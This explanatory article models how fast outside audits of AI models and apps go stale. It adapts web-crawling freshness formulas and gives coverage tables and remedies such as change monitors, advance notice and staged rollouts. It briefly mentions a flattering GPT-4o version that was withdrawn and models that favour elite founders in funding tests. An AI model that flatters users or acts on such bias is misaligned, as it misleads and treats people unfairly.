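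Cho and Garcia-Molina also checked whether web pages change at random. They crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the formula. Daily visits could not show the pattern for pages that changed faster. A page updated on a fixed schedule would not fit the formula. Nobody has made a comparable check for AI models, and the two monitoring studies that supply the rates below found too few changes to make one possible.

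### Audits every six months

| Changes a year | Chance that an audit still holds after six months | Coverage, audits every six months | Coverage, yearly audits | Interval needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 65% | 81% | 67% | 91 days |
| 2.4 | 30% | 58% | 38% | 33 days |
| 12 | 0.2% | 17% | 8% | 6.5 days |

The first two rates come from Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored API endpoints. The third is illustrative and assumes an app that its developer changes monthly. OpenAI announced changes to existing ChatGPT models about that often, though the changes were spread over several models. With the higher estimate given earlier, 3.7 changes a year instead of 2.4, coverage falls from 58% to 46%.

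New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and Facchini points out that an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. If the tool runs on a model that changes 2.4 times a year, the audit describes the current version for about 38% of that time. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

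The formula applies to evenly spaced audits. If auditors come at random times, coverage falls to 1/(1 + λT), which lowers the middle row from 58% to 45%. Random audits are harder for a company to prepare for, but some of the gaps between them are long.

Even with a 90% average, the chance that an audit still holds falls to 81% just before the next one. Someone who wants to print an expiry date on a report might prefer a stricter rule, such as the day the chance drops below 90%. That day comes 45 days after the audit at 0.86 changes a year, 16 days at 2.4, and 3 days at 12.

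### The cost of late results

If results appear L years after the test, every published audit is already that old when people first read it. Coverage is then

e^(−λL) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

A three-week delay cuts coverage in half for the app that changes monthly, from 17% to 8%. More frequent audits can't fully make up for the delay. With an audit every 6.5 days, coverage would be 90% without the delay and 45% with it, and even daily audits could not raise it above 50%. To reach 90% for an app that changes this often, testers would have to publish within about three days, however often they tested. Outside testers usually have a week or two with a model, so testing alone takes longer than three days.

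For an endpoint that changes 0.86 times a year, the same delay lowers coverage only from 81% to 77%. A study that takes six months to appear has a 65% chance of describing the endpoint's current version on the day it comes out, compared with about 0.25% for the app. Academic researchers with slow methods are therefore much more likely to publish current findings if they study a stable API model, although most of the public uses the app.

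### Estimating a rate from occasional visits

To use the formula for a particular product, an auditor needs its rate of change. Counting the visits that find a difference gives too low a figure, because two changes between visits look like one. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out a correction in a companion report. If a tester checks k times a year and finds a difference on x of n visits, the estimated rate is

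λ = −k × ln((n − x + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose a tester checks an app every month for a year and finds a difference on 8 of 12 visits. The simple count is 8 changes a year, and the corrected estimate is about 12. If the tester finds a difference on all 12 visits, the formula gives 39, but this figure depends heavily on the 0.5 included to keep the answer finite. A tester who visits monthly can't distinguish 40 changes a year from 100.

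The correction also assumes that changes last. Monthly visits would probably miss a four-day fault like Claude Code's length limit, so the estimate is a rate of lasting changes.

### Changes that come in clusters

In practice, some products change much more often than others, and most endpoints in the study behind the 0.86 figure had no detected change. Suppose that half of a group of products never change and the other half change 4.8 times a year, so the average is still 2.4. With audits every six months, average coverage rises from 58% to 69%. But coverage is 100% for the products that never change and 38% for the rest, so the average overstates coverage for customers who depend on a product that changes often.

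Changes also cluster in time. If the app's 12 changes a year came in six pairs, with the changes in each pair about a day apart, the first would put the audit out of date and the second would have no further effect. Coverage with six-monthly audits would then be about 32% instead of 17%.

Changes tend to cluster just after launches, which is also when most outside audits appear. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant twice in its first 50 days as ChatGPT's default. An audit of a new model may therefore go out of date sooner than you would expect from the product's yearly average. If auditors waited a month or two, their results would stay current longer, but the first users would have no audit in the meantime.

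The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can undo a change. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and restored the previous one, any audit of that earlier version became valid again.

### If only one change in five matters

So far, we have assumed that every change makes an audit out of date. But a move to new graphics cards, for example, may set off a monitor without affecting any of the audit's conclusions. If each change has a one-in-five chance of mattering, independently of the others, the formula still works with λ divided by five.

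| Changes a year | Changes that matter | Coverage, audits every six months | Interval needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.17 | 96% | 455 days |
| 2.4 | 0.48 | 89% | 163 days |
| 12 | 2.4 | 58% | 33 days |

Coverage for the app depends heavily on the share of changes that matter. With audits every six months and a three-week delay, coverage is 8% if every change matters, 51% if one in five does and 83% if one in twenty does. Outside audits of the app would be nearly useless at 8% coverage and quite dependable at 83%.

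Nobody has measured this share. The monitoring studies counted changes but didn't test whether they affected advice, bias or safety. The repeated tests found shifts in behavior, but it is unclear how many changes caused them. Measuring the share would require running the same audit immediately before and after each change in a long series of known changes. Developers could do this most easily, since they have both versions and know the dates.

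The share also varies between audits, because it depends on the finding. In Facchini's venture capital test, for example, models from five providers gave more money to founders from elite universities in all 16 runs over 13 months, including runs on the successors of retired models. A report limited to the claim that these models favor elite graduates would have stayed correct through every change.

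A report that gave the size or form of the bias would have been out of date for the next model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,000 more. For its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

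Facchini also reran five of the 2026 models under the same names five weeks later. Three showed no reliable change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders clearly grew, from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and GPT-5.6 Sol's seemed to halve, though the evidence was weaker. One clear shift among five models can't be used to estimate the missing share, because nobody knows how many of the five models had themselves changed. Each model was also rerun only once, which isn't enough to show how much its results normally vary.

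Part of the difficulty is deciding which changes matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends certificates that lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, but acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on which changes should count. AI auditors have no equivalent of the thresholds accountants use to decide whether an error in a company's books is material.

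### Dividing a fixed number of audits

Few testing groups have the budget for 90% coverage of every product, so they have to choose how often to check each one. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking items in proportion to how often they change always gives lower average coverage than checking them all equally often. If the budget is small, average coverage is highest when testers skip the items that change fastest.

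Suppose an auditor can do four audits a year and has three products to cover, which change an average of 0.86, 2.4 and 12 times a year. Auditing the first two twice each and ignoring the third gives average coverage of 47%. Moving one audit to the third product lowers the average to 45% at best, because that audit goes out of date so quickly.

Following this advice literally would be a mistake if the third product is ChatGPT, because the calculation gives every product equal weight, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Cho and Garcia-Molina suggested in preliminary work that more important items deserve more visits, though not necessarily in proportion to their importance. When a product changes too fast, it would be better to find another way to keep its audits current.

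### What each remedy changes

The table's baseline is a product that changes 2.4 times a year, with audits every six months and a three-week delay. The figures are based on the assumptions that every change is important and that each remedy works perfectly.

| Remedy | What it alters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Audit whenever a monitor detects a change | The interval between audits, T | 87% |
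| Audit each change before it goes live, with three weeks' notice | The delay, L | Up to 100% |
| Keep the audited snapshot available, so that its rate is 0.86 | The rate of change, λ | 77% |
| Audit each change during a six-week gradual rollout | How many users get a change before its audit appears | About 97% of users |
| Test the live app instead of the API | Which product the audit describes | 51%, but for app users |

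**Audits after a detected change.** If testers start an audit as soon as something changes, the product lacks a current audit only during the three weeks after each change. Coverage is e^(−λL), or 87%. This takes about 2.4 audits a year instead of two, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better timing. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks for changes at $0.52 per endpoint per year, at the average prices of the endpoints they watched.

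The larger burden is the audits that false alarms and trivial changes set off. If only one change in five matters, four out of five audits prompted by a change will confirm what the last one found. A short set of tests after each alarm could show whether a full audit is needed, but it might miss changes those tests don't cover. Monitors also can't reach consumer apps, and a label in each reply that names the model isn't a reliable substitute. In Facchini's test, Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted while its label stayed the same.

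An imperfect monitor is still useful, and web crawling again supplies the formula. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, worked out how far to trust a stored page when alerts about changes can be false or missing. Applied to audits, the chance that one still holds after t years and n alarms is

e^(−αt) × (share of alarms that are false)^n

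where α is the yearly rate of changes that the monitor misses. Suppose that the monitor catches 80% of the 2.4 changes a year and that half of its alarms are false. After three months without an alarm, the chance that the audit still holds is 89%, compared with 55% if nobody had been watching. One alarm lowers it to 44% and a second to 22%.

Real alerts can be much worse than this. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, mostly at Google, checked the alerts that websites send through sitemaps, files that list a site's pages and when they changed. For one large set of pages, fewer than one alert in five matched a real change, and more than half of the changes had no alert. One reason is that the people who run websites and search engines disagree about whether a corrected typo or a new advertisement counts as a change. A developer's change log could have the same weakness if the developer and the auditor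 disagree about what is worth reporting.

Advance notice shortens the delay because testers can begin before the change goes live. This works only if they also get the new version early and the developer doesn't alter it before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies flag upcoming changes to their auditors, and argues that this would also help companies avoid accidentally making their own products worse.

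Promises of notice mostly cover model retirements, and companies don't always keep them. OpenAI and Mistral both promise at least six months' notice for their main models. In the two cases Facchini could check, one at each company, customers got about three months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes.

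Urgent repairs would still need an exception. Companies might also save up small changes and release them together, which would lower the rate of change but make each change more likely to matter.

A customer who can stay on the audited snapshot gets a lower rate of change, but not zero, because the serving systems still change. At OpenAI this happens a few times a year, according to documentation that Facchini cites. Old models also take up hardware that the company could use for newer ones, and they keep their old faults. Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, which could help later research but doesn't oblige it to keep selling access to the models.

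**Gradual rollout.** Suppose a company moves its users to a new version in equal daily steps over six weeks, and the audit appears after three. Half of the users will have moved by then, and the average user will have spent about 5 days on an unaudited version, instead of 21 if everyone had moved at once. The company can also stop the rollout if the audit goes badly. However, it has to run two versions at the same time, and users still waiting keep any fault the update was meant to fix. This approach doesn't suit an app that changes monthly, because each rollout would overlap with the next.

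The formula assumes that an audit is accurate on its first day. But the results of an API test may not apply to the app even then, and repeating the test more often wouldn't help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors verify that the system they test, including its configuration, matches the one the public uses.

Testing the app takes more work, since testers may have to copy messages by hand, and the results probably go out of date sooner because more layers can change. At 12 changes a year, the 51% in the table would be 8%. Companies could reduce the work by letting auditors send automated tests through the same prompts, router and filters that ordinary users get. They would have to trust the auditors with access to parts of the product that they usually keep private, and the auditors would need a way to confirm that the company wasn't treating the test route differently.
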